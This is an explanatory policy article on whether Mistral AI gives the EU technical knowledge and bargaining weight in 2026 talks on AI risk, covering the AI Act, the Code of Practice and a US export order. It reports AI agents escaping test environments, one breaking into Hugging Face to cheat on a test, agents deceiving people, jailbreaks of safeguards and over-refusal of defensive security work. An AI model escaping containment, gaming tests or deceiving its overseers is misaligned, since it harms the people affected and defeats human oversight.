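# Mistral AI and Europe's influence in international talks on AI risk

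## Mistral, the EU's rules for AI models, and the talks on AI risk

Mistral AI is a company in Paris that trains large general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other firms can build into their own products. No other European company does this at a level close to that of the leading developers, the US and Chinese companies whose models are the most capable at a given time. Governments are discussing how to limit large-scale harm from advanced AI, through shared standards, monitoring or restraint in building it. The European Union already has a law on the subject and wants a large role in these talks. Observers disagree about whether having Mistral helps it get one.

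### The last European developer of its kind

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023. Mensch came from Google DeepMind and the other two from Meta. In a Bloomberg profile that Fortune carried in January 2025, Benoit Berthelot and Mark Bergen traced the wish for a French AI champion to Jean-Charles Samuelian-Werve, the head of the French health insurer Alan. In the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, he feared that Europe would miss AI as it had missed the internet, and he took a two-page plan for a non-profit laboratory with French state backing to the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel. After he joined up with Mensch, Lample and Lacroix, the group dropped the non-profit plan and started a business. Samuelian-Werve became an adviser and a major shareholder, as did Cédric O, a former minister under President Emmanuel Macron.

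Mistral became known for its open-weight models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of such a model and run it on their own machines, and the developer cannot take it back afterwards. The company earns money by adapting the models for customers, selling software to run them and renting out computing capacity. Its selling point is control, because a bank or a ministry can keep its data in-house and need not depend on one supplier's prices and plans. In its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral reported more than 125 large corporate customers, including Airbus and HSBC, and operations in 20 countries.

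Mistral became Europe's last near-frontier developer, one that trains large models itself but trails the leaders, mostly because its rivals gave up. At the start of 2024, Europe still had several start-ups that could plausibly compete with OpenAI and Google. A year later, according to Fortune, well-funded rivals in Germany and the UK had faltered or stopped making major models. Mistral's own position was also insecure. Its models looked inferior to Meta's, investors speculated about a takeover, and Mensch had to deny that the company was for sale. Mistral survived, and with Mistral Large 4 it remains a near-frontier developer.

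Funding has since become less of a concern. Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion, up from €5.8 billion in 2024. South Korea's Samsung Electronics led the round, with PSG Equity and the Scaleup Europe Fund, managed by the investment firm EQT, as co-leaders. ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, led the previous round and invested again. So did Nvidia, several American venture capital firms and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and funds managed by BlackRock invested for the first time. Mistral did not disclose the size of any investor's stake. The company has its seat and management in Europe and is subject to European law, but a good part of its capital is American or Asian.

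### The AI Act's rules for model developers

The EU's AI Act dates from July 2024. The European Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI systems by the risk of their uses. According to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, the member states' governments and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models later, during negotiations in which Mistral lobbied hard.

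That chapter has two levels of duty. Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the threshold for this first level at 10^23 FLOP, or arithmetic operations, over the whole of training. The heavier level covers models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. Their providers must also notify the Commission, test the models for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and intrusion.

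A model falls into the heavier category if it has "high impact capabilities". Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the entry point. The Commission can also place a model in the category by decision. Compute is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can count it before anyone has tested the model, and officials can apply the threshold without judging each case from scratch.

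*Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation commitments in the EU's Code of Practice unless they pose systemic risk. An open-weight developer whose model does pose systemic risk loses that exemption and also takes on safety duties, so its obligations increase more than a closed developer's would.

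The threshold is also old. By 2025 CSET already listed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in 2023, among the models in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the law, and Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. It has been slow to use this power. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September, and that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the load on their own firms. In February 2026 a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) noted in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold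 a looming test* that two months later the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross it.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, some new prohibitions and a wider enforcement role for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. There have been no reports of a new compute threshold, and 10^25 FLOP appears to be still in force in December 2026. Raising the threshold would do little for the leading developers, whose newest models would probably exceed it anyway. It would help companies just behind them, and Mistral is the obvious European example.

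### The Code of Practice

The Act is vague about what it means to "assess and mitigate" a systemic risk, so the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models. The third chapter, on safety and security, is only for the few providers of the most advanced models, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* explains.

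Under the safety chapter, a provider may release a model only when its assessment finds every risk acceptable. The provider first writes a framework that defines, in measurable tiers, how much risk it will accept. It must then examine every model for four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and compares the result with the tiers. If the risk is too high, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The provider sends the AI Office a report explaining its reasoning. After release, it monitors the model and must report the most serious incidents quickly, for example within two days if critical infrastructure is affected.

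Each company chooses its own tiers, which is the weak point. CSET observes that fixing the tiers in advance stops a provider from loosening its standard just before a launch. However, a provider can still set a loose standard from the start. The public sees only summaries of the frameworks and reports, and only in limited cases.

Sources disagree about the legal effect of signing the Code. CSET wrote in July 2025 that signatories would have a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators would take adherence to the Code as proof of compliance with the Act. The European Parliament's researchers wrote in October 2026 that only formal European standards can create this presumption, and that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. Their account is safer to rely on because it is later and more specific. Signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it a clearer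 idea of what the AI Office expects, but does not create a presumption that it complies with the Act.

The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists Mistral, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The Code has thus brought most of the leading American companies into one written procedure, which is more than any international agreement has done, but none of the well-known developers from China, the other country whose companies matter most, is on the list.

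### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the Commission could ask questions but could not impose penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) on the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore more than 3 percent of turnover. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

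On paper, these powers are about the strongest any government has over frontier models, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reaches the same judgement. But the European Commission has told providers that it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and will use its powers where these are not enough. It also has few staff to enforce the rules. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quotes an official who put the AI Office at 145 staff, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

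### The talks in December 2026

In July 2026, days before those powers took effect, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American platform on which developers share models and data. An agent is a model that takes actions on computers by itself. Soares describes the breach as the first reported case of an autonomous agent carrying out an unexpected cyber operation, and OpenAI called it unprecedented. Although it looked like exactly what the AI Act was for, Adam Satariano and Cecilia Kang of the New York Times found that it fell into a grey area, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Uuk (2026) summarises their report in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The Act works through access to the European market, so it has the least power over a model that its developer has not yet put on any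 market.

Other incidents followed over the summer. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, has cited agents that escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

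European leaders concluded that they needed other governments. In her State of the Union address in September, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer work on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). About a week later, António Costa, who chairs the meetings of the EU's heads of government, asked the UN General Assembly for global rules with the UN at their centre, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). The EU has also backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety.

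The EU is pursuing an agreement through the G7, the G20 and the UN. The G7 is a small group of rich democracies that already cooperate closely, but China is not a member. China belongs to the G20 and the UN, where agreement is slower and has to suit many more governments. The United States belongs to all three, so the EU cannot avoid American opposition by switching forums.

President Donald Trump has called the idea that AI threatens human existence a "hoax", and his administration rejects international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Trump has also tied the EU's digital rules to trade. When the EU announced that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act, he accused it of "robbing" American companies and warned of consequences. He would presumably respond the same way if the EU fined OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act. This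 helps to explain why, as Satariano and Kang reported in September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation. The costs could be high if other countries did not follow.

The US midterm elections in November gave the Commission new hope. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly, according to voter surveys, because of worries about AI and data centres. Barbara Moens and Henry Foy of the Financial Times then reported that the EU was renewing its push for a global pact; Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises their account. Von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss the matter with Congress, though she said it would take time. That opening is limited, because Congress can pass laws that bind American developers and can embarrass a president, but it cannot negotiate with foreign governments in his place.

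Mistral has been close to these discussions, if not part of them. When European leaders met in Dublin in November to debate how to build up the continent's AI industry and keep the technology safe, Mensch took part alongside Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who has become one of the best-known people warning about AI. The summary in Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026) names no other guest. Mensch's invitation doesn't show that he influenced the leaders, and any influence could have gone the other way.

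### What a home developer might give Europe

The claim that Europe needs a company like Mistral to "have a seat at the table" conflates knowledge, bargaining power and credibility. A government can have any of these without the others.

Knowledge here means that officials understand enough about how developers build and test advanced models to tell a workable proposal from an empty one. If the G7 discussed a limit on training compute, for example, someone on the European side would have to know how a company could hide a training run and what an inspector would need to see to catch it. The EU already needs this kind of knowledge to enforce its own rules. In an open letter to EU leaders in November, The Future Society and other groups pointed out that the AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check figures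 for compute use and test results. People who have trained large models would be useful for that, but they may not need to work for a European company, since a government can also hire them.

Bargaining weight is the ability to change what others agree to by offering something, withholding it or doing without it. The EU already has some because American developers do not want to lose its market. A European developer could add to it by improving what Europe is left with if the talks fail. A government whose hospitals and ministries run on American models has to consider what happens if the supplier or the US president cuts them off. It can hold out longer if it has a tolerable substitute at home. This kind of influence depends heavily on the quality of the substitute, whereas a company can teach officials a fair amount without having the best model.

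Europe's credibility depends on whether other governments believe that it means what it proposes and would keep to it. When von der Leyen calls for slower development of frontier models, an American official can reply that American companies would bear the sacrifice. That reply would be less convincing if a European company faced the same limits. But having a developer at home can also damage Europe's credibility. France and Germany want a higher compute threshold in order to relieve local firms, which a sceptical negotiator in Washington or Beijing could cite against Europe.

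There are four views on how Mistral affects Europe's influence. Some people think the company gives European officials a technical understanding that they could not easily get from foreign developers or academics. Others think it gives Europe bargaining weight, because a continent with its own models is harder to threaten and more worth dealing with. Sceptics reply that Mistral is too far behind the leading developers to affect anyone's decisions. Some critics think it does harm, because its commercial interests and lobbying pull European governments away from the strong rules they ask other countries to accept.

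## The case that Mistral gives European officials technical understanding

Training a large model takes thousands of chips running together for weeks or months, and much of what the staff learn from it is never published. Researchers tend to publish the methods that worked and leave out the failed runs, the data they discarded and the safety training that made the model useless. Outside testers receive only the finished model and have to guess why it behaves as it does. A government that can question the people who planned the training should write better proposals and be harder to mislead.

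Mistral employs such people. In October 2026, it announced that it had trained its largest model, Mistral Large 4, from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Its staff have at least five kinds of knowledge that a negotiator could use.

### What a developer knows

The AI Act already uses training compute to decide which models are dangerous, and a treaty might well do the same. A developer can calculate this figure by multiplying the model's active parameters (those it uses to process each token, or word fragment) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. The multiplier is six because each parameter takes part in about two operations to process a token and four to work out how to adjust the model. Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, so it would reach the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations after about 34 trillion tokens.

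An inspector who cannot see the data can estimate the total operations in a training run by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed the software achieves, and the length of the run. A Grace Blackwell chip performs roughly 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If Mistral's 3,800 chips achieve 40 percent of that speed, they pass 10^25 operations in about a month.

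The 40 percent is an assumption that a dishonest developer could exploit. A company that declares 20 percent while achieving 40 has hidden half of its training compute, though an engineer who has run such a cluster has a good idea whether 20 percent is believable. A developer could also understate the compute it uses for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback on the results. Mistral spent three more weeks on this training after the preview of Large 4 on 6 October. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, which looks a lot like serving customers from outside, so a developer could record it that way. It could also split a run between data centres. A negotiator who knows all this will ask for chip-hours and electricity records instead of accepting a declared total.

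Safeguards come from training too. Developers show the model harmful requests and reward it for refusing, and they usually add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Mistral reports that the final version of Large 4 refused 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests, averaged over prompts from three test sets. People who have trained such refusals know not to rely much on that figure, because an attacker can rephrase a request until one version gets through, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can train many of the refusals away. A treaty clause that required models to refuse help with cyberattacks would therefore do little to prevent misuse of open-weight models, unless the test covered the model after someone had tried to remove its safeguards.

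Refusals can also hinder defensive security work, which diplomats may not expect. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's team tried to respond using Anthropic's models, but the models refused much of the work. The team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*. Mistral makes a similar point about a test in which a model must reproduce a software flaw and then repair it. Large 4 scored 82 percent, while several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral has a commercial interest in stressing the problem because it sells models that refuse less of this work, but Hugging Face's experience is independent evidence of it.

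Outsiders have a harder time finding out how much money and time safety tests take. A serious test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons requires specialist staff and computing time, and it may delay the revenue from a product. If the G7 discussed a rule giving outside testers eight weeks with every advanced model before its release, some developers would probably say the delay would ruin them. European officials could ask Mistral how long its own tests took, how many people worked on them, and whether the rest of the company had to wait. Mistral released the weights of Large 4 after a public preview of 23 days, and it kept training the model throughout. An official who knew what the testers did in those 23 days would have some basis for judging whether an eight-week requirement was reasonable.

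Negotiators also have to write limits for models that do not exist yet. Developers get an early view of these models because they train small ones first, extrapolate to large ones, and watch scores rise during training. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on tasks in a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent during the three extra weeks, and Mistral reported "no signs of saturation". Mistral's staff, unlike outsiders, could follow the progress between those two scores and make a fair guess at what three more weeks would bring. That guess would help a diplomat decide whether a compute limit needs review every five years or every six months.

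People who build models are also better placed to notice when another developer exaggerates. Companies can overstate what their models do to impress customers, or how difficult a safety measure is so that they can avoid it. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France* reports that Mensch offered a judgement of this kind to a French commission of inquiry. He discussed Mythos, an Anthropic model known for finding security flaws in software, and argued that Mistral's own models, or Chinese ones, could find the same flaws. If he was right, limits on Mythos alone would protect nobody, and European governments would not need to concede much to get access to it.

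### How the knowledge could reach officials

Mistral has given governments plenty of formal advice. Mensch sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI in 2023, and he warned the commission of inquiry against letting Mythos scan the French army's code, saying the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse. He was advising a customer not to use a competitor's model, which raises the question of how far officials can trust advice from a company with a stake in their decision.

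Mistral's written advice is mostly about business conditions. In its policy playbook, *European AI*, the company asks for faster visas, simpler reporting and defined thresholds for systemic risk. One proposal, however, could help officials learn something about how models work. Mistral wants the EU to let developers of general-purpose models use its regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out systems under a regulator's supervision. An AI Office engineer who followed such a trial closely would see failures that might never appear in a report.

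While independent experts were drafting the Code of Practice, the Commission held workshops for model providers, where Mistral could explain what a company of its size can measure and document. American providers had the same opportunity, and the finished Code does not attribute provisions to individual companies, so it is difficult to tell what Mistral contributed.

Mistral staff who move into government would bring more knowledge than any workshop could. The playbook proposes an exchange between AI companies and universities, in which professors would spend up to a year at the companies and the companies would send experts to teach, but this scheme doesn't cover government. The best-known move between Mistral and the French state went the other way, when Cédric O, a former minister, brought the company an understanding of government.

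Government contracts bring Mistral and officials into more regular contact. In January 2026 the French Ministry of the Armed Forces awarded Mistral a framework agreement, which sets the terms for later orders, according to TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026). The agreement gives the armed forces access to Mistral's models, software and services, according to Gend's *Mistral AI wins French defence AI framework agreement*. Affiliated bodies such as the atomic energy commission, the aerospace laboratory ONERA and the naval hydrographic service can use them too. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the work, and the models run on French infrastructure. The deal builds on a 2025 cooperation agreement. The public health agency Santé publique France also has a partnership with Mistral to try out AI in its core work.

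Military engineers who adapt a Mistral model to their own needs will learn how much further training can change it, including its safeguards. This would help anyone negotiating about open-weight models. But the engineers won't learn how Mistral planned the original training run unless the company tells them. They also work for one member state's armed forces, while the officials who speak for Europe about AI risk are mainly in the Commission and other ministries. Someone would have to pass the knowledge on to those officials, and defence ministries tend not to share what they know.

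### The testing of Mistral Large 4

The most promising contact so far came in October 2026. When Mistral opened the preview of Large 4, it announced that it would test the model with "cybersecurity leaders, vetted partners, and state authorities" before releasing the weights. These testers were to get the same model as the public, but with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities.

That is unusually good access, and it is the right kind for an open-weight model. Officials who test only the public version see how the model behaves while its safeguards hold. Testing a less moderated version before the weights are released gives them a better idea of what they will have to defend against afterwards, while they can still ask the company to wait.

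Mistral did not name the state authorities, and none of them appears to have published a result. At the release on 29 October, Mistral wrote about its work with cybersecurity vendors and quoted the American consultancy Booz Allen, which praised the model's ability to find flaws in source code. Goodtech's *Mistral Large 4* lists Cisco, Cloudflare and Orange Cyberdefense as early adopters. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI would be an obvious state tester, but there is no public confirmation that it took part. It is also unclear whether the authorities could have delayed the release or asked for changes.

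The timing also limits what the authorities can have learned. Mistral kept training Large 4 during the test period and released a considerably more capable model than the one it had previewed. Unless the authorities received updated versions, they tested a weaker model than the one anybody can now download. According to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026), the release of the weights revealed little about the model's strengths and faults, and Orange Cyberdefense still intended to test it in depth.

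Even a perfect test would have shown officials only what this model can do. To learn how Mistral trained the safeguards, or which attempts failed, they would have had to talk to the engineers. They may have done so, since the two sides ran the test together, but neither has described such a conversation.

### What officials learn without Mistral

The AI Office's safety unit is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that it had 36 people in July, and it has hardly grown since. Even so, the Commission now gets a lot of information from the companies whose models worry it most.

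At first, European officials' access to models depended on the goodwill of the companies that made them. In May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. The Commission had not yet decided who would use it, but a spokesman named the EU's cybersecurity agency, the AI Office and the Commission's technology department as possible recipients, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. Anthropic proved harder to deal with. But when models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests, officials quoted by Euronext said the companies told the Commission before telling the public.

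Since August the Commission has had the power to require AI developers to provide information. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission first used its new powers that month to demand information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

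OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily handed over documents about the summer's incidents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said the first requests to providers of the most advanced models covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On security, the Commission asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

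Uuk writes that the Commission sent the same two companies further questions in November, which also covered changes in their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials were assessing the replies by early December, and that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January.

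Mistral could not have answered these questions, because they concern events inside two American companies, but it could help the Commission judge the answers. In July, as Stan describes, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and they broke into Hugging Face to cheat on the test they were taking. If OpenAI now writes that it has isolated its test environments properly, a few dozen officials have to decide whether to believe it. An engineer who builds similar environments for training agents would spot a weak answer faster than a lawyer. This use of Mistral is more modest than what its supporters usually have in mind, but it is probably the most practical one.

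European officials have sources of technical understanding other than Mistral. A Scientific Panel of independent experts advises the AI Office. Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and its vice-chair, Nicolas Moës, have backgrounds in research on AI risk and policy. The office also keeps its own overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which it presented to one of its advisory bodies in November.

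France also has its own evaluators at INESIA, a national institute for AI evaluation and security that opened in January 2025. It brings together ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the measurement laboratory LNE and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation (LNE, 2025). ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*, an account of a research day in December 2026, describes how the institute's staff measure how far models can contribute to cyberattacks, how much sensitive biological and chemical knowledge they reveal, and how they respond to competing narratives in public debate. The results support the enforcement of the AI Act. In 2027 the institute plans to strengthen its skills in adversarial testing, follow up incidents, and cooperate more closely with the international network of AI safety institutes.

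ANSSI's account does not mention Mistral. Although Mistral is based in France, the French government decided that it needed public servants who can test models themselves.

### How much of it only Mistral could supply

Expertise on compute is what officials could most easily find elsewhere. The arithmetic is public, and engineers at cloud companies and public supercomputing centres know what share of its theoretical speed a cluster achieves. Mistral's experience is also limited to relatively small clusters. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, told Nolan that the company trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster, "a fraction of what all the competitors use". A government hiding a very large training run might spread it over several much bigger sites, and Europe would need people who have worked at such sites to detect it.

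Mistral has experience with safeguards, but its record is mixed. Desmarais (2026) reports in *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda* that the Institute of the Estonian Language judged all four of the Mistral models it evaluated likely to use Russian propaganda. The evaluation predates Large 4, and the cause may be the training data as much as the safeguards. Still, a government that wants the best advice on safeguards might not go to Mistral first. Because Large 4 is open-weight, researchers in a public laboratory can download it, remove its refusals, train them back in and see where they fail, all without the company's help. They could do the same with a Chinese open-weight model if Mistral did not exist.

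Hired testers can work out the direct cost of a safety test, but only a developer knows what the delay costs, so Mistral would be useful here. However, it is a smaller company than OpenAI with a less capable model, and its figures would be a better guide to what it could bear than to what OpenAI could. Mistral would also have to comply with any rule the talks produced, which gives it the same reason as the American companies to quote a high figure.

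Mistral's lag behind the leading developers matters most for forecasting. Its staff can predict what a model like Large 4 will do after more training. But Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 had already scored 60.9 percent on Terminal-Bench when Large 4 reached 41 percent, and negotiators most need to know about the leading developers' unreleased models. Mistral can make an informed guess about those, but so can a good academic. An engineer hired from OpenAI or Anthropic would know more at first, though confidentiality agreements could limit what they shared and their knowledge would become more outdated each month. Officials need the developers to keep them informed, which is why the Commission's power to demand information is so important.

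Mistral can expose another company's exaggeration only if Mistral has done the same work itself. If an American developer argued that nobody can keep reliable records of chip use, Mistral could contradict it from experience. But Mensch's claim about Mythos concerns a model that his company did not build. Large 4 has since done well in cybersecurity. Mistral says the preview ranks among the top five models in the world on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and LeMagIT agrees that the later results support the company's claims in this field, though they show weaknesses in programming. These results do not establish that Mistral's models could have found the flaws that Mythos found.

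A domestic developer such as Mistral has one advantage over hired experts. Its knowledge stays current because it keeps training new models, whereas an engineer who joins a ministry stops doing so. Governments can reduce this problem by hiring engineers for short periods, but they then have to keep hiring. Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a state can recruit from the industry. American companies are also up to date, and know more, but their government can interfere. In June a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks. That order concerned the use of the models, but a similar one could presumably stop a company from showing unreleased models to European officials. Mistral would then be the most advanced developer those officials could still talk to.

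There is no well-known public case in which Mistral's technical knowledge changed a European position in AI risk diplomacy, and Mensch's appearance in Dublin is no exception. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that Mistral doesn't give officials technical understanding, because officials often consult companies in private and seldom say whose argument persuaded them. The authorities that tested Large 4 could improve the evidence considerably by saying who they are and what they learned.

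## The case that Mistral gives Europe bargaining weight

Supporters of Mistral think the company gives other governments four reasons to make concessions to Europe, which even a well-informed negotiator needs. Europe could fall back on Mistral's models if Washington cut off access to American ones. A European company gets a seat when governments invite AI developers to their meetings. Europe could undermine an agreement on restraint by letting Mistral stay outside it. It also has a product that other middle-sized countries can unite around. These arguments became stronger in June 2026, when Washington did cut off access.

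### The US order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strong safeguards for general use, and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that only a small number of trusted organisations could use, to find and repair software flaws. Three days later, a US export-control directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

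The letter did not explain the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same.

Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreigners than with Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. If Fortune's reading is right, Europeans lost access because of a domestic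 American dispute that did not involve them, which should reassure them little more than being targeted as foreigners.

Americans regained access first. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised US agencies early access to future models, staff to work alongside their testers, and computing power for their research. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic's account of the settlement mentions no European government.

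European politicians reacted angrily. Gabriel Attal, the presidential candidate of Macron's party, likened the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Jordan Bardella, from the French far right, and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands joined calls for European control over AI. The liberal group in the European Parliament condemned Trump's decision and asked for faster investment, according to Aziz-Rohlje's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026). A few people were content to see the models go, including Aura Salla, a member of the parliament, who argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because of the danger of cyberattacks.

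The Commission's response was milder. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", The Decoder reported, and called the episode another example of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty.

Speaking in Ireland on 14 June, on his way to a G7 summit in France, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they accepted the situation and did not "build out and diversify". "It is never a good idea to have one option," he added (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). He had spent 45 minutes discussing AI with Macron on the night of the order. Carney, a former central banker, also compared reliance on a few AI models to the "model risk" of the 2008 financial crisis, according to The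 Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

### A substitute for American models

Carney's remark about one option is a brief version of the fallback argument. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, gave a longer version within days in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The council described the suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch", the remote shutdown of a service on which others depend. It recalled that Adobe suspended its software services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order by Trump, and that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him. The council concluded that Europe would take a great risk if it built only applications and left the underlying models to others. It named Mistral as one of the few places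 in France where developers can work at the frontier of AI.

Mistral had warned customers for two years that the US could cut off access to its rivals' models. The Next Web's *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals* judged that the shutdown had handed the company its argument "on a plate". Because the weights are open, a ministry that has downloaded a Mistral model can keep using it whatever the US government decides.

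But in June, few Europeans needed that protection. AI Frontiers noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considered comparable to Fable, remained free of controls, so a European firm that lost Fable on Friday evening could have switched to OpenAI before Monday. Other developers' open-weight models were only months behind, and most business tasks do not require the best model. European public administrations had not yet built American AI deeply into their work.

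Cyberdefence was the exception, because an attacker with a stronger model may find a flaw before the defender does. The EU had obtained access to Mythos about two months after the first American organisations did. Mistral would matter more if the US government restricted all American developers at once and European governments did not want to run their hospitals and ministries on Chinese models.

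### An invented bargain

A substitute can be worth having even if nobody uses it. Suppose the United States and Europe are negotiating over access to American models and some related trade, and a deal would create a gain of 100, an invented figure, for them to share. Neither side will accept less than it would have without a deal, so each gets that fallback first, and they split the rest equally. Economists call this rule the Nash bargaining solution.

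The US fallback is 40, because American companies have plenty of other customers. Europe's is 10. Together these take up 50 of the 100, and each side gets half of the other 50, so Europe ends up with 10 plus 25, or 35. If a better Mistral raises Europe's fallback to 30, only 30 remains to split, and Europe gets 30 plus 15, or 45. Europe gains 10 points without replacing any American models, because it would be better off than before if there were no deal.

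| Invented case | US fallback | Europe's fallback | Left to split | Europe's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe has a poor substitute | 40 | 10 | 50 | 35 |
| Mistral provides a good one | 40 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Europe has only Chinese open-weight models | 40 | 25 | 35 | 42.5 |
| Europe makes failure costlier for the US | 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 |

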